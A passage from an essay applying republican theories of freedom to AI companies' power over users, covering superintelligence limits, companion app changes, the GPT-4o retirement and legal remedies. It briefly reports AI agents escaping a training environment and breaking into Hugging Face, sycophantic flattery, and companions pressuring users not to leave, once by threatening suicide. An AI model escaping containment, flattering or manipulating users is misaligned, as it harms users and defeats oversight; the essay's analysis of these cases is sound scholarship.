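Even AIs that stayed independent of one another might restrain each other only for their own purposes, as rival kings do. People would then be safe only while the rivalry happened to protect them. To have a check of their own, people would need the power to start a challenge themselves and have the result enforced.

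### Limits on capability

People could also avoid creating so large a gap in ability. This is closest to Sparrow's own conclusion that if AI research really might lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the less drastic proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

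Altman and Brockman come close to making the republican objection. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post that contains the proposal, they also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

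A republican would want to know which safety methods could justify raising a limit. If people get better at monitoring and overruling AI systems, they have a stronger check and can reasonably allow more capable systems. But Faisal reports that the limits could also loosen as confidence in alignment grows. Alignment concerns what an AI wants, so greater confidence in it would give people more reason to expect kindness but no more control. The first limit, at least, would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring gives people something like the notice Ruth needed before she could complain, but someone would still need the power to overrule the AI.

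The limits also need a measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this about a week earlier. He published figures that fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's equivalents in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But he pointed out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A company could therefore keep its score above an agreed minimum and still make its models much more capable.

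Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. They say that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of its closed training environment, and that the pause put the company at a disadvantage against its competitors. The risk of falling behind by holding back alone is a good reason to want shared rules. But a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, and companies that agree on a limit could also agree to raise it.

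In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that people should democratically decide the bounds of AI systems, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a process for this. Altman and Brockman now say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That decision would bind the companies only if an outside body could measure their models and halt the training of any that exceeded the limit. The body would also have to start work while the models were still weak enough for people to stop.

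## AI companies that treat their users well, 2023 to 2026

The companies that might agree to such limits already have power over the people who use their products. Suppose Alan, a widower, talks most evenings to an AI companion he calls Bea. It asks about his bad knee and remembers his wedding anniversary. The company that runs the service charges him a fair price and has never given him reason to complain. But it could change Bea's personality tonight or shut the service down.

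### The model and the company behind it

The model that writes Bea's replies has the most direct influence on Alan. If it told him falsely that his daughter no longer wanted him to visit, it would misrepresent one of his options, which counts as interference. Whether it could dominate him is less clear, because Pettit requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power, and a model may not be aware of anything even if it can accurately describe how to sway a lonely man. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's view that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone, though they may transmit the will of the people who made them.

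The provider is an easier case. Pettit counts companies as agents, and a company that publishes a model's retirement date clearly knows it can retire the model, but it may not know how that would affect anyone. A provider that thought of Bea as a toy would be like George before he read the will, because it would know that it controlled a product but not that it controlled most of Alan's conversation. On Pettit's account, it might not yet dominate Alan in that respect. It would no longer have this excuse once enough users had told it how much of their conversation depended on its product.

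The provider can also retrain or replace the model, which limits what the model can do to Alan but gives him no control over either of them. His position is much like Clara's when a judge she had never heard of supervised George, because he is safe from the model only while the provider chooses to restrain it. Most of the republican case therefore concerns the provider.

### Rewriting a companion from outside

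In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (March 2026), the philosopher Lange defines unilateral relationship revision power as the provider's ability to rewrite how an AI interacts with someone from a position outside the relationship, where the user cannot hold the provider to account. Lange argues in seven steps that this power matters morally.

1. Friends and partners expect commitment from each other, confide in each other, and expect a chance to make up after a quarrel.
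2. These expectations presuppose that no outsider determines how one of them behaves, can alter it at will, or can replace one of them while the relationship carries on.
3. A provider can do all of this to an AI companion.
4. It acts from outside the conversation, so a user who objects can confront only the companion, which did not make the change.
5. Anyone who deliberately leads people to rely on them takes on obligations to those people.
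6. Providers give companions names, memories and a warm manner in order to produce the expectations in step 1, which the arrangement cannot support.
7. So it is wrong to design a companion in this way, unless something more important outweighs the wrong.

Lange supports step 3 by comparing a companion with a nanny. Parents can set a nanny's hours and ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but they cannot rewrite her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire somebody else. A provider can rewrite Bea overnight and keep the name and memories. For step 4, Lange uses *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about the trick, she could not hold Christian answerable for words that were not his, and Cyrano would still be outside the relationship.

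Lange says this wrong is not reducible to republican domination, although the provider's power over the companion meets Pettit's conditions for arbitrary interference. Like a republican, Lange objects even to a provider that never releases a harmful update. But Lange's complaint depends on step 6, so it does not apply to a provider whose software is too dull and impersonal for anyone to become attached to, however much its users rely on it.

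The remedies differ too. A provider could satisfy Lange by making Bea less affectionate, so that Alan no longer expected it to last. A republican would say that Alan was still subject to the provider's decisions and now had a colder companion. A republican could also be content if an outside body could overrule the provider, whereas Lange thinks outside safeguards only partly replace being answerable within the relationship. Both would approve of a companion that ran on Alan's computer and that only he could alter.

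An obvious objection is that Alan knows Bea is software, and the terms of service include a notice that it may change. Lange answers with the example of a financial adviser who wins a client's trust through months of personal attention. A line in the contract disclaiming any special duty would not cancel the expectations that the adviser's conduct had created. This is convincing for a user whom a company has encouraged for months, but less so for one who has already watched the company change the companion twice and can hardly be reasonable in expecting permanence. The republican complaint does not weaken in the same way, because it never depended on what Alan expected.

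### Replika in 2023

In February 2023 Luka, which runs the companion app Replika, released an update that removed sexually explicit role-play. Users who had talked to their companions for months or years now described them as cold, distant or a different person. Lange cites research by Hanson and Bolthouse on Reddit discussions, which found that users treated the lost features as part of their companions' identities and called the removal a betrayal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises another study, in which users regarded the change as equivalent to their companion's death.

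A company can have good reasons to remove sexual content, and some users may have been better off without it. The users could not have stopped the change even if Luka's reasons had been bad. Some of them kept talking to the altered companion, hoping to rebuild trust, but Luka could alter it again at will.

### GPT-4o from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, though many people used it as a companion. It came out on 13 May 2024 and was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. In April 2025 an update made it flatter people and agree with harmful ideas. OpenAI admitted that the model had become too sycophantic and reversed the update within days.

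On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an attachment to it. One user described the model as a partner in a creative business, lost without notice, while others described it as a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

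These subscribers could not be sure of getting GPT-4o even when they selected it. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model during a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It added that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some people and said it had not made the decision lightly.

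GPT-4o left ChatGPT as scheduled. Four days later OpenAI also withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave outside developers the updated model from ChatGPT, though they could still use a version from November 2024. Lange points out that a single companion may combine parts from several companies, so a firm that sells companions may be subject to a larger firm's retirement schedule. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the replacement, GPT-5.1, one of the two models that the feedback had shaped, left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

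### Had OpenAI been checked, or was it kind?

Protest seems to have acted as a check on OpenAI when it brought back GPT-4o in August, but nobody outside the company could order it to do so. The protest was embarrassing and may have threatened subscriptions, and Pettit allows that the prospect of disgrace can restrain powerful people. OpenAI still decided whose feedback counted, who would get the model back and for how long. Lange writes that even a reversal is a further exercise of the provider's power.

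Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts and found that posting peaked around the model's final retirement in February 2026, yet OpenAI did not give way as it had in August. It may have given way in August because many customers might have left, and gone ahead in February because few would. Or it may have given people six months to adjust, as a considerate company would, and retired the model once it thought it had met their needs. The public record fits both explanations.

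Neither commercial pressure nor kindness would give an individual user much to rely on. Commercial pressure protects her only while enough other customers want the same thing. In a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people, who could lose something they valued with little effect on the company's income. The percentage may understate demand, because people with free accounts could not choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI acted out of kindness, she was protected only as long as it believed that keeping the model was kind.

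OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o, and its switching of models in sensitive conversations was also a safety measure. Both may have been good for the users concerned, but OpenAI made that judgement itself and acted on it. One of the August protesters compared this to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". A republican could have accepted both measures if someone independent had heard the users' objections and had the power to overrule the company, even if that person had then agreed with OpenAI.

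### How many people depend on AI, and how much

People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study, which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI model Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. It calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

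Severe cases were rare. In the most common kind, Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion about being under surveillance. These cases made up 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Another version of Claude rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

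A small number of users relied on Claude for almost everything. They asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about message limits and losing their conversations. Some called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Unlike the master in the republicans' standard example, Claude could not punish anyone for disobeying. Anthropic had more power over these users than Claude did, because it set the message limits and could close their accounts.

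In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average. A provider that judged its treatment of users by their ratings could therefore make them worse off while sincerely believing it was being kind. But this is evidence about harm, which matters on any theory of freedom. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how much users depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and a user whom Claude had never misled would depend on that goodwill as much as one whom it had.

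Two studies from September 2026 looked more closely at people who were attached to an AI companion. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were about 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Many of the companions made it hard to leave. One woman had decided to delete the app after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another woman's AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

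The most alarming companion threatened to kill itself if its user left. Another user had created it, based on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat is weak evidence of what the company intended. The excerpts came from sixteen people who chose which ones to share, so they show that such things happen but not how often. If a company does design companions to plead with people who want to leave, it misrepresents what leaving would do. That is interference, so even someone who doesn't object to unused power can condemn it.

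Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably by someone aged 13 to 17, though nobody could confirm the writers' ages. One writer kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, and a third built a replacement platform because waiting for access to return was intolerable. These accounts show how much power a company can acquire over some young people without threatening anyone, but they do not show how common such dependence is among teenagers, because the researchers had searched for signs of attachment and overuse.

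### What the provider remembers

Alan has told Bea about his marriage, his debts and the names of his grandchildren. A rival service could offer him only what Bea offered on the first evening. In the terms used for Ruth's flat, his history with Bea makes switching harder and his best alternative worse, and both effects grow the longer he stays.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that an AI service's memory of its users is a form of power in its own right. People who know each other forget most of what they say, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An AI service can keep everything a user says, search it and combine remarks made years apart. They think this imbalance exists even if the AI is benevolent and never abuses what it has stored. A user who is aware of it may start to watch what he says, much as the subjects Quentin Skinner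 describes did under a king who left them alone.

The record would also help the company in a dispute. If Alan claimed that the company had promised to keep Bea unchanged, it could search years of conversations for anything that supported its case, while he would have only his memory. Dorri and Zwick offer these ideas as propositions for others to test, and they accept that a moderate amount of AI memory probably helps people.

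Giving Alan a copy of the record would help with the dispute, but it might not let him leave. Some of the Reddit users Namvarpour and colleagues studied had copied their old conversations and moved them to another account. One thought the same character on another service would not feel like the same companion. A company can hand over everything Alan told Bea, but a different model will respond to it differently. Someone who mainly needs an assistant to remember his invoices and deadlines would lose much less by switching.

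### Is this domination?

The case against calling it domination has three parts. Alan agreed to the terms. He can cancel his subscription and try Nomi, Kindroid or another Replika competitor. And changing a product does not stop him from speaking his mind, changing jobs or exercising any other basic liberty.

Hamilton, by contrast, thinks that advertising and social media algorithms, and the companies behind them, meet Pettit's conditions for domination even when they do not interfere with people. In one of his examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because targeted advertisements on other devices might spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit the algorithm, as a slave might to suit a master.

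Hamilton has two replies to the objection that users can leave. First, leaving may be extremely hard, since avoiding Google's data collection would mean doing without most of the internet, even for work. Second, people who leave still live under politicians and laws that the platforms have helped to choose by influencing everybody else. He agrees with critics that newspapers and television have had similar power for decades, and thinks republicans could object to that too.

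The ring is a poor example because advertisements that spoil a surprise do not remove the option of buying a ring, and Hamilton quotes Pettit's requirement that interference be a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choices worse. Much of what he says about feeds that influence moods and opinions has the same weakness, because influence is interference only if it misrepresents people's options or takes them away. His first reply also applies better to email and search than to companions, which most people manage without. His second reply is harder to dismiss, because if enough voters got their political information from one company's model, Alan would have reason to care how the company trained it even if he had never used it.

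The argument from consent is weak because, as O'Shea said of employment contracts, agreeing to someone's power does not limit it. Competition helps some users more than others. By Wu's count, 28% of the #keep4o posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. These users were attached enough to GPT-4o to campaign for it, while OpenAI's figures suggest that nearly everyone else had moved to a newer model without much trouble.

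The point about basic liberties is the hardest for republicans. Pettit says that an employer who decides not to offer someone a job only fails to add an option, and a provider could say the same about ending Bea. Pettit also requires that a person be able to exercise a basic liberty without anyone's voluntary cooperation. This condition ruled out hand-holding, and it also rules out having a companion that runs on a company's computers. So a republican who follows Pettit should say that Alan's provider has unchecked power over something Alan cares about a great deal, but that this alone does not make him an unfree person. Many people will find that too mild, given how users described losing their companions. Lange's theory explains the users' complaint better, because the complaint is about a relationship that the company encouraged and then changed.

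The answer changes if people need the service to exercise a basic liberty. Hamilton mentions Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor until OpenAI cut off his access to end the campaign. Hamilton accepts that this may have been reasonable, but objects that a company made the decision. Suppose Alan loses his sight and comes to rely on the same provider's AI to read his post, deal with his bank and apply for work. The company could take away much of his practical ability to work and manage his property by closing his account. If no other service could do these things for him without undue hardship, the provider would dominate him in the serious sense, even if it had never closed anyone's account without good reason. A programmer who could switch to a competitor's model in an afternoon would have much less to complain about.

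## What contestation and exit offer AI users in 2026

Suppose the company that runs Alan's companion, Bea, suspends his account because an automated filter misclassified a remark about his late wife's morphine. He will want to know why and to have someone review the decision. If that fails, he may want to take his conversations elsewhere.

Ruth, the tenant, needed notice, reasons, a safe way to complain and someone who could reverse the decision. How far an AI user has similar protection depends on whether he can start the remedy himself, whether someone outside the company decides, and whether that decision can bind the company. A remedy that he cannot start helps him only when somebody else takes an interest in his case. If the company decides the case itself, or can ignore an outsider's decision, he still depends on its goodwill.

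| Remedy | Can the user start it? | Does an outsider decide? | Can the decision bind the company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal inside the company | Yes, against some decisions | No | Only while the company abides by it |
| Notice of a model's retirement | No | No | No |
| Out-of-court review under the EU's Digital Services Act | Yes on online platforms, but probably not for a private chat | Yes | No |
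| Export of personal data under EU law | Yes | Yes, a regulator or court if the company refuses | Yes, but only as to the data |
| Explanation under the EU's AI Act | Yes, after certain decisions made with high-risk AI | Yes, if the firm refuses to explain | It must explain, but need not change the decision |
| Move to an open-weight model, which anyone can download | Yes, with the right equipment | Nobody needs to | The developer cannot take back a copy |
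| Public input into a model's rules | Usually only if the company asks | No | No |
| Yearly audit under the Digital Services Act | No | An auditor reports, and the European Commission can act on it | The auditor's advice cannot, but the Commission's decisions can |
| Audit under the White House accord | No | An auditor reports | No |
| Suit under California's companion-chatbot law | Yes, if a violation injured the user | Yes, a court | Yes |
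| Suit by a state government | No | Yes, a court | Yes |

### Appeals to the company

Alan would probably appeal to his provider first. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, says that users can generally appeal when the company closes their accounts, and that a human agent reviews the appeal. If Alan's provider did the same, a person might see within minutes that the filter had misunderstood him.

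That person would still work for the provider and would apply its rules to decide whether Alan had broken them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes an internal complaint process for "certain moderation decisions", and replacing a model is not moderation. So Alan could appeal if the company suspended him for something he wrote, but not if it gave Bea a new personality.

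Internal appeals can get companies to change their decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or about 50 million. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. A republican would add that each reversal depended on the company's willingness to make it.

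OpenAI also has a general dispute procedure. According to OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions*, a user fills in a form, and either side may go to arbitration if they have not settled within 60 days. An arbitrator is an outsider whose ruling binds the company, but who mostly applies a contract the company wrote. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for instance, lets it restrict content, limit features or close accounts when it finds violations. An arbitrator might decide that Alan had committed no violation, but would say little about whether the rule was a good one.

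### Why Europe's appeal system mostly misses chatbots

The EU has built the largest system of outside appeals against technology companies. Under its Digital Services Act, a user who disagrees with an online platform's moderation decision can take it to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that there were eleven such bodies in September 2026. All were free to users, and the platform paid the fees regardless of who won.

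The bodies cannot impose a settlement. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, both sides must only engage with them in good faith, and users can still go to court. Sullivan and his co-authors trace the system to an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that recreated content moderation as a laboratory game. Outside review made the platforms' decisions more accurate, but the reviewer's decision was binding on the platform, and complainants paid a fee, refunded only if they won. Lawmakers made decisions under the DSA non-binding because they feared that private bodies would take over the courts' work. The fee disappeared because users preferred bodies that did not charge one.

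Sullivan and colleagues, who run a working group of platforms, think free complaints encourage quantity over quality. They may be right, but a republican would hesitate to restore the fee, since it would deter people with little money. The loss of binding force matters more, because the experiment gives no evidence that a review that a platform can ignore would have the same effect.

Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that deals mainly with social media, has the most detailed recent figures. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. Reviewers overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time when they could see the content, but often they could not. They asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. The centre also cannot tell how often platforms carry out its decisions.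 A user with an excellent case can therefore lose because the platform holds the evidence, as the housing trust held the only log of what happened at the fire exit. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed, lists exchanging information and carrying out decisions among five areas that need work.

Alan probably could not use this system. The right to out-of-court review belongs to users of online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public, and his conversations with Bea are private. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest tier of duties, but its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated on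 the same day, are platforms.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe ChatGPT as a hybrid, because it doesn't search the web in many conversations. They think it is unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Some of OpenAI's other services, including its public catalogue of user-made chatbots, look more like platforms. Someone whose chatbot OpenAI removed from the catalogue would have a better claim than Alan. But even on a platform, the right covers decisions about a user's content or account. It would not have helped Replika's users in 2023, whose companions changed because the company changed its product.

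### Explanations and companion chatbots

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a firm or public body uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Credit scoring and hiring are typical cases. If a bank used such a system to refuse Alan a loan, it would have to explain the system's role and the basis for the decision. The right was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Alan could not use the right to ask why Bea had changed, because changing a companion's personality is not a decision of this kind.

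California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers services like Bea. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a procedure for conversations about suicide that includes referring the user to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order and damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

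A Californian in Alan's position could therefore sue and get a court order that the company had to obey. But the order could enforce only the duties in the law, which concern safety and honesty. An operator that met all of them could still retire Bea whenever it liked. A care ethicist might think that California's legislators had chosen the right things to regulate, but a republican would point out that they had protected users from several bad uses of the provider's power while leaving most of that power in place.

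### Leaving with the data, or with the model

OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice before it removed GPT-4o in February 2026. That was long enough to save conversations and try other services, but nobody outside the company could postpone the date.

European consumer law adds a little to this. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a company that makes a service noticeably worse for a consumer must warn the consumer, who can then cancel free of charge within 30 days. The right to cancel does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost. Cancelling would get Alan out of the contract, though he would still have lost Bea.

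Alan could take his data with him. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided, and to have it sent straight to another company where this is technically feasible. Regulators can order a company to comply, but they do not think the right covers conclusions the company has drawn from the data. Alan could export everything he had said about his marriage, but perhaps not the provider's notes on which subjects cheered him up.

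An export would be much more useful if the new service could run the same model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable equipment can run a copy that nobody else can rewrite or retire. The best of these models are some months behind the best closed ones, which may matter less to Alan than to a programmer. He is unlikely to own or want to maintain the equipment, but several companies can host the same open model, and he could move between them.

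The calculation used for Ruth's flat also shows how much this could help Alan. Suppose Bea is worth 100 a month to him after he has paid for her, the closest rival is worth 40, and moving costs him 60, or 5 a month over a year. His floor, the value he could get by leaving, is 35 a month, so the provider could take away 65 before he gained by leaving. If another company could run the same model with his exported memories, the alternative might be worth 95. His floor would rise to 90, and the provider could take away only 10. This would not work if Bea's manner came from further training that the provider did not share.

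### Public input into a model's rules

All these remedies leave the provider to write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to help draft principles for an experimental version of Claude, but the company decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a doctoral thesis on AI and republican freedom, Maas (2025) compares such arrangements to a benevolent dictatorship. In a chapter with Aarón Moreno Inglés, Maas argues that consulting the public does not reduce developers' power over it if developers can leave people out or choose which suggestions to use. The AI Act does little about this. Its introductory text says developers should involve outside experts and other interested people "when relevant", and leaves developers to decide when that is.

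Maas wants the law to give participation "teeth" by requiring an independent party to take part in the design process, suggest whom to consult, and check what the developers did with the answers. Developers would also have to publish what people told them, and those people could object to how it was used or ignored. Maas does not think the law should list which groups to consult, since even two hospitals in the same country may work differently.

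This would be a real improvement on voluntary consultation, but Maas does not specify whether the independent party could hold up a release until the developers have answered an objection. It needs that power to act as a check, because developers could ignore a party that can only advise and report.

Maas also suggests changing who owns AI, for example through cooperatives. If Alan and the other users owned the provider, they could vote out its directors, but he might still lose Bea. The few people still choosing GPT-4o at the end would have lost any vote about keeping it. Members of a small minority need some rights that do not depend on winning votes.

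Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the public has to be involved in deciding how an AI should behave. People disagree deeply about this, and no expert can prove that one set of rules is correct. Some philosophers conclude that the people the rules affect should choose them, since otherwise a few people would impose their values on everyone else.

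Steingrüber and Baum test this with an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its user can easily switch to a different assistant or go to the shop, nobody has coerced him. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the people who wrote its rules may have coerced him. Experts could therefore set an AI's rules without a vote and without coercing anyone, provided that people could always choose among AIs with different rules. Voting has its own difficulties. Some people may reasonably reject the voting procedure, and the few principles that everyone accepts may be too thin to govern an AI. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against monopoly and against AIs that all have similar rules.

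Their argument relies on exit where others rely on voting. It fits the case of the meat-buying assistant better than that of Bea, who has no close substitute. It also has an awkward consequence for safety rules. If a law or an agreement between companies imposes the same rule on every service, users can't escape it by switching, so the public has a stronger claim to a say in that rule than in one that a single company has adopted.

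### Restraint that companies choose and restraint that others enforce

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay may well make people safer, but Anthropic decided how long it would last and will decide whether the improvements are good enough. A republican would therefore compare it to a kind master's decision not to use the whip, which leaves the master's power unchecked.

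The White House has secured some outside scrutiny of AI companies, but little that it can enforce. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors may find problems that no user could see, and a company that breaks a public promise to a president may still face consequences. But the accord behind these deadlines is voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors themselves.

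The Digital Services Act requires the largest services to be audited. Each year, these companies publish an assessment of the risks they create and an outside auditor's report on their safeguards (Scott and Jahangir 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The company pays the auditor and can reject a recommendation if it explains why. But the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. ChatGPT must comply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that independent researchers will then be able to request data from OpenAI to study the risks.

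These duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic calculated that it was well below that number in the six months to October 2025. A companion app with 50,000 devoted users would also be far below it. The threshold makes sense for risks to elections, which grow with the size of the audience. But it is a poor guide to domination, because a small company can have a great deal of power over each of the few people who depend on it.

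California's suit against OpenAI is an example of enforcement. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI may win, but if it loses, it will have to do what the court orders, whether or not it agrees.

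The suit came four months after the break-in, and Alan could not have brought it. But a republican would also value the state's ability to sue before it is used, because every AI company has to take it into account, just as a master's power matters before he uses it. Hamilton doubts that national institutions can control multinational companies and would rather rely on larger institutions such as the EU. His doubt has less force here because OpenAI has its headquarters in California.

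Anyone who judges these measures by the harm they prevent might still prefer Anthropic's delay, because six weeks of security work could do more good than years of litigation. To get both advantages, a company could sign a contract that lets an outside body decide when training may resume, provided the company could not change the terms alone.

### A teenager in crisis

Jonah is sixteen and talks to a companion app most nights. One evening he writes that he wants to die. The app stops the conversation, shows him a crisis line number and locks the companion for three days. Jonah says the companion is the only one he can talk to. He could appeal or install another app without that restriction.

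A republican would notice that the company had cut Jonah off on its own authority. He should get a reason, and someone outside the company should be able to overrule the decision. Pettit's theory is about adults, but Gheaus's version for children supports much the same conclusion, because its test is whether anyone can act against Jonah's interests with impunity. It also suggests that the review should start automatically, since he may be in no state to ask for one.

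A care ethicist would ask what Jonah needs tonight. An appeal that takes weeks would not help him, and she would keep the lock if it made him safer, whatever he said about it. But she might also object to the lock, because he has told the one listener he trusts that he is in danger and it has gone silent, much as the social care office did when a dying woman asked for someone to hold her hand. She might prefer the companion to stay available in a plainer form until a person could join the conversation. We would need clinical research, rather than either theory, to find out which is safer.

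The two views disagree most sharply about the other app. Republicans usually want leaving to be easy, but here the threat of losing users works against Jonah. If teenagers leave whenever an app restricts them, careful companies lose users to careless ones and have a reason to relax their rules. A care ethicist would try to keep Jonah from switching, but a republican would hesitate, because whoever could stop him might also be able to stop Alan.

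Suppose an independent advocate, trained in crisis work and employed by neither the company nor Jonah's parents, could talk to Jonah within an hour. The lock stays on while they talk, and afterwards she can order the company to lift it, change it or keep it. Both views can accept this, because Jonah gets a person who responds to him and the company no longer has the final say. Since the advocate now has power over him too, a republican would want someone to review her decisions afterwards, as with any proxy.

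Such a service would have to be large. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, which is about 333,000 a day if there are 100 million conversations daily. If one in a hundred of these led to a call, advocates would take about 3,300 calls a day, about 28 times as many cases as Appeals Centre Europe receives. If each advocate took ten calls a day, the service would need 330 on duty every day, which is expensive but not absurd for an industry of this size. If there were too few advocates, Jonah would have to wait. Lifting the lock automatically after an hour would put him at risk, while leaving it on would return the decision to the company. It would be better to leave it on and fine the company for the delay, provided the company was responsible for funding the service.

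The advocate would not settle the disagreement about leaving. A law like California's makes apps more alike by requiring every operator it covers to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. But it does not cover an open-weight model on Jonah's laptop, and somebody would have to control the laptop to keep him away from the model. A care ethicist could accept that control for a few days if the people around Jonah thought it necessary. A republican could accept it too, but only for a fixed time and with a review, and not as a reason to check the age and identity of every adult who downloads a model.

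Jonah is also more likely to leave if he thinks the advocate will repeat everything to his parents. She can't promise complete secrecy, because she may have to send help, so she should tell him at the start what she would have to pass on.
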